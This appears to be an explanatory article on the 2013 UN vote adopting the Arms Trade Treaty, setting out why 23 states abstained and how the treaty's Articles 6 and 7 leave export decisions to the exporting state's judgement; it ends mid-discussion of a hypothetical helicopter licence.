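# Objections by abstaining states that the Arms Trade Treaty favours arms exporters

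## The Arms Trade Treaty and the vote of 2 April 2013

The Arms Trade Treaty is an international agreement on the trade in conventional arms, meaning weapons that are not nuclear, chemical or biological. The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, adopted it on 2 April 2013, and it entered into force on 24 December 2014. Peter Woolcott, the Australian diplomat who presided over the last round of negotiations, describes it in *Arms Trade Treaty*, a note for the UN's legal library, as the first binding agreement negotiated at the UN to set common standards for transfers of these weapons. The League of Nations had drafted a convention on the arms trade, but states never adopted it. The UN's press release on the vote, *Overwhelming Majority of States in General Assembly Say ‘Yes’*, put the trade at $70 billion a year.

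The vote was 154 to 3, with 23 abstentions. Several of the abstaining states, including Cuba, Ecuador and Indonesia, complained that the treaty favours exporting states, which license arms sales, over importing states, which receive the arms. Many states are both. An international agreement on who may have the most advanced AI chips and models could draw the same objection from other states, because the firms that make them are based in only a few.

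### What the treaty covers and requires

*The Arms Trade Treaty* (United Nations, 2013) applies to eight categories of arms: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and missile launchers, and small arms and light weapons. The first seven come from the UN Register of Conventional Arms, a reporting scheme that dates from 1991. The treaty covers imports, transit, trans-shipment and brokering as well as exports. It does not apply when a state moves its own weapons abroad for its own use and keeps ownership of them.

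The treaty covers ammunition and parts in separate articles, with lighter rules. A state must control their export and apply Articles 6 and 7 before authorizing it, but the treaty's duties on diversion and annual reporting refer only to the eight categories. The treaty covers parts only if they are exported in a form that allows the weapon to be assembled.

There is no international licensing office. Each state that joins (a "State Party" in the treaty's language) runs its own national control system and decides on each export itself, within these rules:

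- **Article 6, prohibitions.** A state may not authorize a transfer that would break a binding Security Council measure such as an arms embargo, or that would break its other international agreements. Nor may it authorize one if it knows at the time that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes.
- **Article 7, export assessment.** Where Article 6 does not forbid an export, the exporting state must assess beforehand whether the arms would contribute to peace and security or undermine it, and whether a user could commit serious violations of the laws of war or of human rights with them, or acts of terrorism or organized crime. It must consider ways to reduce the danger, and must refuse the licence if it still finds an "overriding risk", which the treaty does not define.
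- **Article 8, importers' duties.** An importing state must provide relevant information when the exporting state asks for it, for instance documents that name the end user, and must be able to regulate its own imports where necessary. It may ask in return about pending or actual export authorizations for arms on their way to it.
- **Article 11, diversion.** Diversion is the leakage of arms to the illicit market, or to users and uses that nobody authorized. Every state involved in a transfer must take measures against it, and the exporting state must assess the risk of it before the arms leave.
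- **Article 13, reporting.** A state reports on its laws and control lists within a year of joining, and by 31 May each year on its exports and imports of the previous year. It may leave out commercially sensitive or national security information.

A small Secretariat collects and circulates the reports, and a Conference of States Parties reviews how the treaty is working.

### The negotiations, 2006 to 2013

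Large exporters had tried before to write rules for the arms trade among themselves. In 1991 the five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) committed themselves to guidelines for conventional arms transfers, but serious disagreements had ended the effort by the end of 1992. According to Woolcott, the same five and Germany were the six leading suppliers of major conventional weapons in the mid-1990s. A group of Nobel Peace Prize laureates led by Óscar Arias, a former president of Costa Rica, launched a code of conduct in 1997, and the European Union agreed on one for its members in 1998.

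The treaty began with the UN General Assembly resolution *Towards an arms trade treaty* of December 2006, sponsored by Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Finland, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. It asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on whether a binding treaty was feasible and what it might contain. When the Assembly's disarmament committee voted on the draft earlier, in October, 139 states were in favour, according to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington. The United States, the world's top arms exporter, cast the only vote against, and two dozen leading buyers and sellers of arms abstained.

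About 100 governments sent in their views. A group of experts met in 2008 and an open working group in 2009. In December 2009 the Assembly called a four-week negotiating conference for 2012, which was to work "on the basis of consensus". Consensus means that a conference adopts a text without a vote and without any formal objection. The rule protects states that fear being outvoted on national security, but it also gives every delegation a veto.

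Governments wanted different things from the treaty. According to Woolcott, exporting states hoped for agreed standards that would let their defence industries compete on equal terms, without excessive new paperwork. Importing states wanted more clarity about their ability to choose the weapons they need for self-defence. Countries that suffer from illicit arms expected a strong treaty to make them safer. The Small Arms Survey's *Breaking New Ground* (2014) likewise reports that some saw the treaty as a way to compete on equal terms with emerging arms exporters.

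The July 2012 conference failed. It lost almost two days at the start to a dispute over the status of the Holy See and Palestine. Its president, Roberto García Moritán of Argentina, presented a full draft only on 26 July, a day before the close, and some delegations argued that they needed more time to study it. Woolcott does not name them in his note. *We have an Arms Trade Treaty! But the hard work starts now* (2013), a blog post from the day of the vote, says the United States blocked agreement and ironically thanks it, since the later text was, in the blog's view, much stronger.

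That autumn the disarmament committee approved a second and final conference by 157 votes to none, with 18 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors UN disarmament meetings, lists Belarus, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, India and Indonesia among the delegations that explained their votes. All six abstained the following April, so the reservations of at least these states were known before that vote.

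The final conference ran from 18 to 28 March 2013 under the same consensus rule. Woolcott, now in the chair, issued three drafts and appointed 11 facilitators to hold informal talks on the disputed parts. On the last evening Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the text, and Woolcott ruled that there was no consensus. None of the 23 states that later abstained was among these objectors. This does not necessarily mean they accepted the text, because one objection was enough to block it and a dissatisfied delegation could keep quiet once another had objected.

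The resolution that had called the conference required its president to report to the General Assembly as soon as possible afterwards. The Assembly decides by majority, so it could adopt the treaty despite the block. Costa Rica introduced the treaty in the Assembly on behalf of 64 other states, and 44 more then joined as sponsors. The Assembly voted five days after the block, on the text that the conference had failed to adopt. Woolcott, the text's principal drafter, has since described it as balanced, but several of the abstaining states denied that it was.

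### The roll

The official roll in the UN General Assembly's *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) records 154 votes in favour, 3 against, 23 abstentions and 13 members not voting. Iran, North Korea and Syria voted against. The abstaining states were Angola, Bahrain, Belarus, Bolivia, China, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Fiji, India, Indonesia, Kuwait, Laos, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Oman, Qatar, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Sri Lanka, Sudan, Swaziland (now Eswatini) and Yemen.

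The abstaining states included arms buyers, but also Russia and China, which are among the largest exporters. China was also a leading importer. Most importing states voted for the treaty.

Angola, which had abstained, and Cape Verde, which had not voted, later told the secretariat of the negotiating conference that they had meant to vote in favour. The official record is unchanged, but the ATT Secretariat's *Treaty Status* page gives a result adjusted for both states, 156 to 3 with 22 abstentions. The Arms Control Association's *ACA Applauds UNGA Support for New Arms Trade Treaty* (2013), a press release from the afternoon of the vote, gives 155 to 3 with 22 abstentions, which matches the official count with only Angola's vote changed.

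Venezuela's objections are part of the debate, but it was not one of the 23 abstaining states. It had announced that it would abstain, its delegate spoke before the vote, and first reports counted it among the abstainers, but the roll has a blank beside its name. Caracas Chronicles' *We're all for universal equilibrium, as long as somebody else pays* (2013), published the day after the vote, explained that Venezuela was so far behind with its UN dues that it had lost its vote, and would have to pay $5,113,575 to get it back. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote when its arrears reach two years' contributions. Ten days after the vote, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon informed the Assembly that Venezuela and the Dominican Republic, another of the 13 states with blanks, had paid enough to drop below the limit (Ban, 2013, *Carta de fecha 12 de abril de 2013*).

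A delegation can put its reasons for a vote on record in a short statement called an explanation of vote. The verbatim record for the morning of 2 April is the UN General Assembly's *General Assembly official records, 67th session* (2013).

### What an abstention does in law

The Assembly's vote fixed the wording of the treaty and opened it for signature, but did not bind any state, including the 154 that voted yes. To be bound, a state must sign and then ratify the treaty or, now that it is in force, accede without having signed. Either way, the treaty binds the state ninety days after it deposits its instrument of ratification or accession with the UN. Sixty-seven states signed on the first day, 3 June 2013, and the treaty entered into force on 24 December 2014, ninety days after the fiftieth ratification.

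The 23 abstentions counted neither for nor against the treaty, which would have passed by 154 to 26 even if all 23 states had voted no. A state that abstained can still join later, on the same terms as any other state. States exempt themselves from part of a treaty by making a formal reservation, and an explanation of vote does not count as one. Under Article 25, a state must make any reservations when it signs or joins, and they must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

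A state's vote in 2013 did not always predict whether it would join the treaty. China and Ecuador abstained but are now parties. *Status of Participation* (Solmirano, 2026) lists Ecuador as the newest member, with the date 26 May 2026. Angola, Bahrain and Eswatini have signed without ratifying, and the other 18 abstainers have done neither. The United States voted yes and signed but no longer intends to become a party, and Pakistan voted yes but has never signed. In August 2026 the treaty had 118 parties, including 33 of the 50 largest arms exporters and 25 of the 50 largest importers.

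The treaty still affects importing states that do not join it, because Article 7 applies to every export that a party licenses, whoever the buyer is. Each time a state that abstained and never joined orders covered arms from a party, the exporting party must assess the export. The buyer has no right to request information about the authorization, because Articles 7 and 8 give that right only to importing states that are parties.

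### Suppliers' charters and supplier groups

In its strongest form, the objection that the Arms Trade Treaty favours exporters is that the treaty is a suppliers' charter, an agreement in which suppliers set the conditions on which others can obtain a good while accepting few obligations themselves.

Part of the background to this suspicion is the supplier groups, in which states that sell sensitive goods coordinate their export controls. Most of their customers are not members. A paper from the American think tank CFR lists four major groups: the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use technology (goods with both civilian and military uses), the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons, the Missile Technology Control Regime, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

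The Indian Panorama's commentary *India To Reject Global Arms Trade Treaty* warned that for India the treaty would become a conventional-arms version of the nuclear suppliers' regime, with similar demands for end-user verification. (India has since joined three of the four export-control groups and applied to the fourth.) The comparison is a poor description of how the treaty was negotiated, because every UN member could take part and any delegation, importer or exporter, could have blocked consensus until the final conference closed on 28 March 2013. It is stronger as a criticism of Article 7, which lets the exporting state judge the importing state without any outside body's approval.

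## What each abstaining state objected to

The complaint that the treaty favours exporting states was not the reason for all 23 abstentions. Eleven abstaining states explained their votes on 2 April and kept to them, and between them they made four different complaints:

- The treaty leaves too much to the exporting state's discretion, meaning the room a rule leaves to the state applying it to decide either way without breaking the rule.
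- It lacks certain prohibitions, above all a ban on arming non-state groups.
- The Assembly adopted it without consensus.
- Rival exporters could use its vague criteria to win sales. Only Russia said this.

The table sorts the 11 statements by complaint. Its main sources are the United Nations press release on the vote and the notes that legal observers took for *We have an Arms Trade Treaty! But the hard work starts now*. A dash means that the complaint from that state appears in neither source.

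| State | Exporters' discretion or advantage | Missing prohibitions | Adoption without consensus | Sales lost to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Text unbalanced; exporters could cancel contracts without penalty | Weak on terrorism and non-state actors | – | – |
| Russia | Criteria too vague | No ban on arming non-state actors | – | Vague criteria could help competitors |
| China | – | – | Its recorded reason; no precedent for later talks | – |
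| Egypt | Subjective application | Aggression left out | Its first objection | – |
| Indonesia | Exporters decide what counts as a serious violation | No ban on arming non-state actors | – | – |
| Cuba | Text favours exporters | No ban on arming non-state actors | Treaty imposed on states that had not agreed | – |
| Nicaragua | Wanted a check on exporters | No ban on arming non-state actors | Wanted consensus | – |
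| Bolivia | Text favours the arms industry | No ban on arming non-state actors | Wanted consensus | – |
| Ecuador | "Highly subjective" criteria; imbalance | – | Attempts to redefine consensus | – |
| Sudan | Missing definitions | No ban on arming non-state actors | – | – |
| Belarus | Unclear references to humanitarian and human rights law | No ban on arming non-state actors | – | – |

The most common specific complaint, raised by eight states, was that the treaty does not ban arming non-state actors. The first column lists more states, but Russia, Belarus and Sudan objected to unclear wording in general, not to wording that favours sellers over buyers. At most seven of the 23 abstaining states individually made the best-known complaint, that the treaty favours exporters.

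According to the UN General Assembly's verbatim record, China abstained because the Assembly was adopting the treaty without consensus, and it added that this should set no precedent for future arms negotiations. It did not object that the treaty favours arms exporters. China has since joined the treaty, which fits an objection to the procedure better than one to the content.

Egypt also objected first to the procedure. It regretted that two conferences had failed to reach consensus and that the Assembly had then adopted a disarmament treaty by vote. It then raised its worry that exporters would apply the criteria subjectively.

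Belarus gave the missing ban as its reason. It also thought the references to the laws of war and to human rights insufficiently clear.

### The abstaining states that did not explain themselves

Eleven other states gave no individual statement that day: Bahrain, Fiji, Kuwait, Laos, Myanmar, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Sri Lanka, Swaziland and Yemen. Six of them belong to the Arab Group. Lebanon, speaking for the group, said its members had hoped to support the treaty but found the text unbalanced. That objection does not explain the six abstentions very well, because 12 Arab states, including Lebanon, voted yes.

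There is little evidence of what the other five objected to. UNODA's *Statements on the Arms Trade Treaty*, an index kept by the UN's disarmament office, covers the written statements delegations submitted during the negotiations. Of the 11 silent states, it lists only Fiji, Myanmar, Saudi Arabia and Yemen. Laos, Sri Lanka and Swaziland appear neither there nor among the speakers on 2 April, so any account of why they abstained is guesswork.

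Angola was the remaining state that abstained. Its delegate told the afternoon meeting that Angola initially had reservations because a treaty this important should be adopted by consensus, but that it was now changing its vote to yes. According to the UN General Assembly's record of that meeting, Angola still wanted clear clauses on non-state actors' access to arms and on the right to defend one's territory. Angola had fought a long civil war against the rebel movement UNITA, which was under a UN arms embargo from 1993 to 2002.

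### Russia's fear of losing sales

Russia, which had a large arms business to protect, told the Assembly that states could use the treaty's vague criteria "to improve competitiveness". *Russia Warns It May Not Sign Landmark UN Arms Treaty* (The Moscow Times, 2013) put Russian arms sales in 2012 at an estimated $8 billion, compared with $8.8 billion for the United States and $1.8 billion for China.

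The fear is plausible because each party makes its own export assessments. A government could cite the criteria to discredit a competitor's contract and still find no overriding risk in a similar contract of its own. But the vagueness of the criteria can also help exporters outside the treaty, such as Russia, which can sell to buyers whom the parties turn away.

This complaint is about the same vague wording that importing states disliked, but it calls for a different remedy. An importing state that fears refusal would gain from an outside check on the exporter or from looser criteria. A rival exporter wants criteria precise enough to hold its competitors to the same standard as itself, even if exporters then refuse more sales.

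### The missing ban on arming non-state actors

The proposed ban applied to unauthorized non-state actors, meaning armed groups or other private recipients that the territory's government has not approved to receive arms. Without the word "unauthorized", it would also have covered licensed arms dealers, security companies and museums.

Nicaragua's delegate called the omission of a ban on arming non-state actors "dangerous", and said that such arming had cost tens of thousands of lives in the 1980s. In that decade the United States armed the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that the United States had broken international law by training, arming and financing them. Nicaragua therefore wanted the treaty to spell out a rule that the court had already applied in its favour, but that had not protected it at the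 time.

Russia also made the ban its main demand. Its ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, called the ban's omission a "considerable systematic flaw" that would make the treaty less effective, The Moscow Times reported. Russia was then supplying arms to the Syrian government, which was two years into a civil war. A ban would have allowed those sales to continue but stopped other governments from supplying the rebels. Syria voted against the treaty partly because it lacked the ban. Its delegate accused some of the treaty's backers of being "fully engaged in supplying terrorist groups" in Syria, according to a BBC report reposted by PeaceWomen.

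The demand for a ban on arms transfers to non-state actors was more than a pretext found in 2013, since it was long-standing and had support beyond the abstaining states. *Prohibiting Arms Transfers to Non-State Actors and the Arms Trade Treaty* (Holtom 2023), a background paper originally written for the 2012 negotiations, traces it through every stage of the preparations. Seven of the roughly 100 submissions that followed the 2006 resolution called for a ban, including those of Cuba, Indonesia and three states that later voted yes (Brazil, Mali and Turkey). In the preparatory meetings of 2010 to 2012, the African Group, the Caribbean Community, the West African bloc ECOWAS and 14 further states raised the issue. So did China, whose delegation said in 2011 that arms should pass only between sovereign states. The chairman's draft papers still left the ban out, and Colombia, China and India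 were among the states that complained.

No state opposed the ban in writing. The United States opposed it orally on the first day of the preparatory meetings in July 2010, saying that arms transfers are a sovereign decision and that blanket prohibitions were not appropriate.

The United States had given a fuller reason nine years earlier, at a UN conference on the illicit trade in small arms. A clause in the draft agreement would have had exporting countries supply small arms only to governments or to entities that governments had authorized. John Bolton, then the US under secretary for arms control, objected that this would rule out help for "an oppressed non-state group defending itself from a genocidal government". He argued that a recipient's status as a government or non-state group does not determine whether it will use arms responsibly. The African Group gave up the clause in the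 early hours of the last night to save the rest of the agreement. In exchange, the conference's president put on record his disappointment that the concerns of "one State" had kept the clause out.

Holtom cites a claim that several Arab states and Iran would have opposed the ban more openly if the United States had not done so for them. The evidence on Iran is mixed, since RFE/RL reported that Iran's foreign minister called at the same conference for small arms to be sold only to governments.

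Others also made the American argument. In 1998 Canada proposed a convention that would have made it illegal to supply military small arms to non-state actors without the approval of the state where they were based. Some states and campaign groups opposed it because it made no exception for armed resistance to a repressive government when no other option was left. African governments had supported such resistance through the Organisation of African Unity, which helped to arm and train Frelimo in Mozambique, SWAPO in Namibia and the African National Congress in South Africa. A ban of the kind proposed in 2013 would have forbidden this help, because the authorities then in power in all three territories would never have approved the deliveries.

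The two positions clashed over the war in Libya in 2011, shortly before the treaty conferences. The Security Council had authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. France, the United Kingdom and the United States took this to permit arming the rebels, but China and Russia did not. France dropped what it called self-defence weapons by parachute, which Russia, China and India reportedly regarded as a breach of the UN arms embargo. All three abstained on the treaty two years later.

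Sudan's position is harder to credit. It gave the missing ban as a reason for abstaining in 2013, but the rebels' defence minister had told UN investigators in 2011 that Sudan and Qatar supplied them with weapons. Qatar denied it. If the minister was right about Sudan, it had made the kind of transfer that the ban would have prohibited.

Definition is also a problem, and the word "unauthorized" only partly solves it. It works for museums and security companies, since their governments can approve them. It does not help with territories that some UN members recognize as states and others do not, such as Kosovo, Palestine or Taiwan, because the parties would disagree about whose approval counts. That makes a global ban difficult but not unworkable. Since 2009, ECOWAS has barred its members from transferring small arms to non-state actors without the importing member's explicit authorization.

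### How far the treaty already restricts such transfers

The treaty does not mention non-state actors as a class of recipient, but it does not exempt them. A party that licenses an export to an armed group must apply Articles 6 and 7 as it would for a government, a point Alley also makes in *Firing Blanks*.

The clearest relevant provision is Article 6, which bans transfers that would break a UN arms embargo. By Holtom's count, the Security Council imposed 11 embargoes aimed at non-state actors between 1991 and 2011. These cover only groups on which the Council could agree, and any of its five permanent members can veto a new one. In six of the 11 cases, the Council had earlier embargoed the government side too, which lends some support to Bolton's point that governments are not always the safer recipients.

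Article 6 also forbids transfers that would break a state's other international agreements. These arguably include the UN Charter, which bans the use of force against other states, so the article could cover cases like that of the Contras. But the supplying state would have to apply this reading to its own transfers.

Under Article 7, the supplier assesses the export itself, and the government fighting the rebels has no say. A supplier that believes in the rebels' cause is unlikely to conclude that it must refuse them arms.

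Alley thinks the treaty also leaves out gifts, loans and leases. New Zealand put on record after the vote that it expected all three to be subject to the treaty's requirements. If Alley is right, a state could give weapons to a rebel movement without making any assessment under the treaty. This gap would matter more for rebels than for governments, because rebels often receive their weapons as gifts.

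The objection therefore describes the text accurately. Whether the omission is a fault depends on whether one thinks states should be free to arm the opponents of some governments. The treaty leaves that decision to the supplier. The demand for a ban thus partly resembles the complaint about exporters' discretion, although here a government worries that its enemies may get arms, not that it may be refused them.

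### Aggression and foreign occupation

Egypt wanted Article 6 to prohibit arms transfers that would serve aggression, meaning one state's use of armed force against another in breach of the UN Charter. A state can invade its neighbour without committing any of the crimes Article 6 lists. An exporter would have to assess the risk of an invasion under Article 7, where it may weigh the threat to peace and security against the arms' possible contribution to them.

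Iran voted no mainly over a related point, the lack of a ban on transfers to foreign occupiers. Syria wanted the treaty to mention the right to self-determination of peoples under foreign occupation, and named Israel. The United Arab Emirates and Lebanon also regretted that the treaty did not mention such peoples' rights, but voted for it.

These proposals would have been hard to reconcile with the other complaints. Governments seldom agree on who is the aggressor in a war, and the Security Council often cannot decide. Without a ruling from the Council, each exporting state would have had to decide for itself which of its customers was an aggressor or an occupier. This would have given exporters more discretion, and over a more political question than most of those in Article 7. Syria also asked for both a right to resist occupation and a ban on arming groups that the authorities have not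 approved, which are difficult to combine. Its proposed ban was aimed at "terrorists", but states may disagree over whether an armed group is a terrorist organization or a liberation movement.

### Adoption without consensus

The procedural objection was that the decision rule changed between the negotiations and the treaty's adoption. Disarmament Insight (2013), a blog on the decision-making in these talks, sums up the 2009 mandate as a call for the highest standards that states could agree on without any nation formally opposing the result. Governments that had doubts about the treaty could therefore take part knowing that they could block it. Three of them did, but the Assembly adopted the text anyway. Cuba said that the Assembly was imposing a treaty on states that had not agreed to it.

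Some states had already tried to bypass the consensus rule on the last evening of the conference. Before Woolcott ruled, delegations argued over whether overwhelming support could count as consensus despite the three objections. Ecuador's complaint about attempts to redefine consensus probably refers to this dispute.

Taking the text to the Assembly was lawful. JURIST's *Arms Trade Treaty Shows Remarkable Progress* (2013) notes that the Assembly had kept the treaty on its agenda from the start, so a vote was always possible. China could have foreseen one. According to Amnesty International's *UN* (2012), a news release on the committee vote that approved the final conference, China voted in favour and Russia was the only one of the six big exporters to abstain. Cuba's word "imposed" is also too strong, because the vote did not bind any state.

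Supporters of the treaty replied that the alternative was a veto for three states. Iran and North Korea were under UN arms embargoes and Syria was at war with part of its own population, so all three had reason to dislike rules on arms transfers. France told the Assembly that all states at the conference had agreed except those already violating their international obligations, but conceded that this was not consensus in the legal sense. Peru said the Assembly had "swept aside the call for a veto", and Paraguay thought the vote made the treaty stronger.

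The reply is persuasive about the three objectors, but other states were dissatisfied too. Acheson and Fihn (2013), in *The failure of consensus*, published the day after the conference, report that several other countries said later that evening that they would not support adoption. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, a paper from the UN's disarmament office, observe that under a consensus rule states can "hide behind" the one delegation that blocks a decision, which makes the opposition look more isolated than it is. The Assembly's vote revealed the others, which included the world's two most populous countries and two of its largest arms exporters.

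Peru's delegate said that the treaty's supporters had made major concessions during the negotiations to get everybody on board, and that the text could have been far more robust. The states they had weakened the text to win over then abstained when the Assembly adopted it. Peru noted that the abstentions were few but came from major players, and that the treaty would change little if the main producers and importers stayed out. The abstaining states lost their veto only at the very end, after it had helped to shape the text.

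Some states that voted yes also disliked the procedure. Morocco regretted the lack of unanimity. *Singapore's Explanation of Vote Following the Adoption of the Resolution* (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2013) complains that certain articles appeared late and went into the final text with little opportunity for debate. This criticism would have been fair even if no state had blocked consensus.

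China feared that the vote would set a precedent for later treaties, and some campaigners hoped it would. In *Arms trade treaty may point a way forward for the U.N*, McDonald (2013), who led Oxfam's arms control campaign, welcomed the vote as an important precedent which showed that "you can change the rules of the game".

Paraguay was wrong to call the 2013 vote unprecedented. In 1996 the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that works by consensus, could not adopt the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote, with India voting against. Australia and Russia both insisted then that the circumstances were exceptional and set no precedent. China said much the same in 2013, but this assurance was less convincing because the Assembly had already made one such exception.

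The Assembly has since gone further. In 2017 a UN conference whose rules allowed voting from the start adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention. No nuclear-weapon state took part, which is the outcome that defenders of consensus warn about. It is unclear whether the arms trade vote led to this treaty. Ebo and Prizeman trace the move away from consensus on nuclear weapons to a working group that the Assembly set up in 2015. They also describe general frustration with the veto, which had blocked all negotiations in the Conference on Disarmament for more than 25 years.

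The treaty's parties debated their rules of procedure at their first conference, in Cancún in August 2015, and many delegations had the failed attempts at consensus in mind. The rules they agreed on require the parties to strive for consensus on matters of substance, but if all efforts fail, two-thirds of the parties present and voting can decide. This rule was in place when China joined in 2020.

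## Subjective criteria: how much is left to the exporter's judgement

Ecuador called the treaty's criteria "highly subjective", and Egypt feared that exporting states would apply them subjectively. A criterion is subjective in this sense if the result depends on who applies it. Two states acting in good faith could examine the same order, and one could license it and the other refuse it without either breaking the rule. The ban on breaking UN arms embargoes is not subjective, because whether the Security Council has imposed an embargo does not depend on which state is applying the ban.

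The objectors treated three problems with different remedies as one. First, the treaty does not define terms such as "overriding", and agreed definitions would solve that. Second, the facts are hard to know, because an export assessment is a forecast of how a foreign army will behave for as long as the weapons last. Better information would help with this. Third, the exporting state is the only judge of its own assessment, and neither definitions nor better information would change that.

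Set out in steps, the objection runs as follows:

1. The treaty's key terms are open to more than one reasonable reading.
2. The exporting state alone chooses a reading and applies it to the buyer.
3. Its decisions will therefore follow its politics.

The conclusion follows only if nothing else makes the exporting state decide each case on its merits. The treaty's requirement that each party assess exports in an objective and non-discriminatory manner might do so, as might court review of licences, which some countries allow. These restraints are probably weakest when a sale matters a great deal to the government, and those are the cases that worried the abstaining states. The terms of Article 7 are also much more open than those of Article 6.

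### Article 6(3): what the exporting state has to know

Article 6(3) applies when a state has "knowledge" that the arms would be used for genocide or other listed crimes. These include grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in war. The crimes are the least subjective part of the rule, because other treaties and international courts have defined most of them.

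One item on the list, "other war crimes", varies from state to state because it covers only those defined in agreements that the authorizing state has joined. According to the UN General Assembly's record of the afternoon meeting on the day of the vote, Switzerland said it reads the phrase as including serious violations of the Geneva Conventions' common Article 3, which applies to civil wars. For states that have joined them, it adds the war crimes in the conventions' 1977 protocols and in the statute of the International Criminal Court. Two exporting states can therefore face different prohibitions on the same sale because they have joined different treaties, not because they judge the buyer differently.

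"Knowledge" is harder to define, because nobody can know in the strict sense what a buyer will do with a weapon next year. The word has to mean some degree of confidence in a forecast, and the treaty does not specify how much. The United States described the rule as applying when a state "knows" that the arms will be used for the listed crimes. Russia read the word as reliable knowledge, which only the exporting state can establish. On that reading, an exporting state that finds the reports about its customer unconvincing does not have knowledge, and no other government can correct it.

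The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants an objective test of a state's knowledge that includes what the state can normally be expected to know from information it has or could reasonably get. Under this test, a state must refuse a transfer if it has "substantial grounds to believe" that the buyer would use the arms for the crimes listed in the treaty. The state has a duty to look for information, but it does not need proof beyond reasonable doubt of past crimes.

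The ICRC's position appears in the *Voluntary Guide to Implementing Articles 6 & 7* (2024), from the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation. In the guide, the treaty's parties collected their own readings of the disputed terms. Most of the states that answered take "knowledge" to mean sufficiently reliable facts or information available to them when they authorize the transfer. Some include what they should have been aware of, while others gave narrower definitions, such as "facts at its disposal".

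The wording matters most when an exporting state would prefer not to know about atrocities. On a literal reading, a ministry that never opens a public report of massacres does not have the facts at its disposal, even though it could easily get them. Control Arms' *Arms Trade Treaty Articles 6 & 7 Flowchart and Indicator Checklist* (2026), from an international coalition of campaign groups, argues that the treaty implicitly requires risk assessments beyond Article 7, the only article that mentions them. This is hard to dispute, since a state cannot apply a ban on foreseeable crimes without trying to foresee them. But the requirement is inferred from the text, and Russia's reading shows that a government can decline to make that inference.

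### Article 7: how an assessment becomes a refusal

Article 7 applies only to sales that Article 6 does not forbid (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2021). The exporting state assesses the risks, considers measures to reduce them, such as programmes agreed with the importing state, and refuses the licence if an overriding risk remains. The assessment must also take into account the risk of serious gender-based violence and serious violence against women and children. If new information emerges after the state has granted the licence, Article 7(7) encourages but does not oblige the state to reassess.

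Article 7 sets a much lower threshold than Article 6(3) by using "could" instead of "would". Nearly any weapon could be used for a serious violation, so this test rules out very few buyers, and the decision depends almost entirely on whether the risk is "overriding".

Some of the treaty's other terms are also vague, though to different degrees. To define serious violations of the laws of war, most of the states that answered the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation refer to the Geneva Conventions and the list of war crimes in the International Criminal Court's statute. One state also includes conduct that is not a crime in itself but becomes serious because it is systematic.

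There is less agreement about human rights. Several states treat any breach of a peremptory norm (a rule from which no state may exempt itself, such as the ban on torture) as serious, and set a higher bar for other rights. Others look at the nature and effects of the act, and their examples of serious violations include arbitrary arrest and excessive force by the police. Arbitrary arrests happen in many countries, so an exporting state that counts them could find some risk in a large share of its customers. It would still have to connect the arrests with the arms, which is easier for rifles than for warships. Indonesia's complaint that exporting states decide what counts as a serious violation is therefore largely right about human rights law, but less so about the laws of war.

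States also differ on how broadly they interpret "facilitate." Some ask whether the arms would contribute significantly to a violation. Others ask only whether the arms would make one easier, and would count a weapon whose mere presence intimidates people into submission.

### Rival readings of "overriding risk"

New Zealand told the Assembly on 2 April 2013 that it would treat an "overriding" risk as effectively a substantial risk, a standard it already used. Iceland omitted "overriding" from its description of the rule, saying that any risk of gender-based violence leading to one of the consequences listed in Article 7 is enough to forbid the transfer. Norway used the word without explaining it.

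The answers in the voluntary guide add several more readings of "overriding risk". Some states also read it as "substantial" risk, and others as "clear" risk. The "clear risk" group consists mainly of European Union members, whose own arms export rules use that phrase. Others would refuse an export if a listed consequence is "very likely", or "more likely than not", after any precautions. Still others define an overriding risk as one that they cannot mitigate sufficiently, or at all. Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Interpreting the Arms Trade Treaty* similarly treats a risk as overriding if mitigating measures cannot substantially reduce or eliminate it.

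An "overriding" risk could also mean one that outweighs the expected benefit. Article 7(1)(a) requires the exporting state to assess whether the arms would contribute to peace and security as well as whether they would undermine it, and in ordinary English an overriding risk must override something. On this reading, a state may license a sale despite a serious risk of war crimes if it expects the arms to do more good than harm. The text neither rules this out nor clearly supports it. Article 7(3) requires refusal for an overriding risk of "any" of the listed consequences, and it has no provision for offsetting a loss under one heading with a gain under another. The guide does not list this reading among the interpretations of the term it reports.

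The range of consequences that can justify a refusal is a little uncertain. The treaty refers to the negative consequences in the whole of paragraph 1, so a threat to peace and security is enough by itself. The guide, however, describes the threshold as applying to the consequences in paragraph 1(b), which are the violations and offences. The difference matters to importing states because "undermining peace and security" is the vaguest item in the article and the easiest to interpret broadly.

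### One licence application under each reading

Suppose that a government fighting an insurgency orders 12 attack helicopters. The exporting state's licensing office estimates a 40% chance that within five years the air force will use them in a serious violation of the laws of war, such as rocketing a village. The buyer accepts pilot training, rules on the choice of targets, and inspections after delivery, and the office lowers its estimate to 30%. (The numbers are invented, and the treaty does not ask for any.)

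Article 6(3) probably does not forbid this sale under any of the readings, because a 30% or even a 40% chance of a crime is not knowledge that the arms would be used for one. Now suppose UN investigators and journalists have reported that the same air force bombed villages in each of its last three offensives, and it wants the helicopters for a fourth. Under the ICRC's reading, the exporting state must refuse because it has substantial grounds to believe the crimes would be repeated. Under Russia's reading, an exporting state that does not consider the reports reliable may go on to Article 7.

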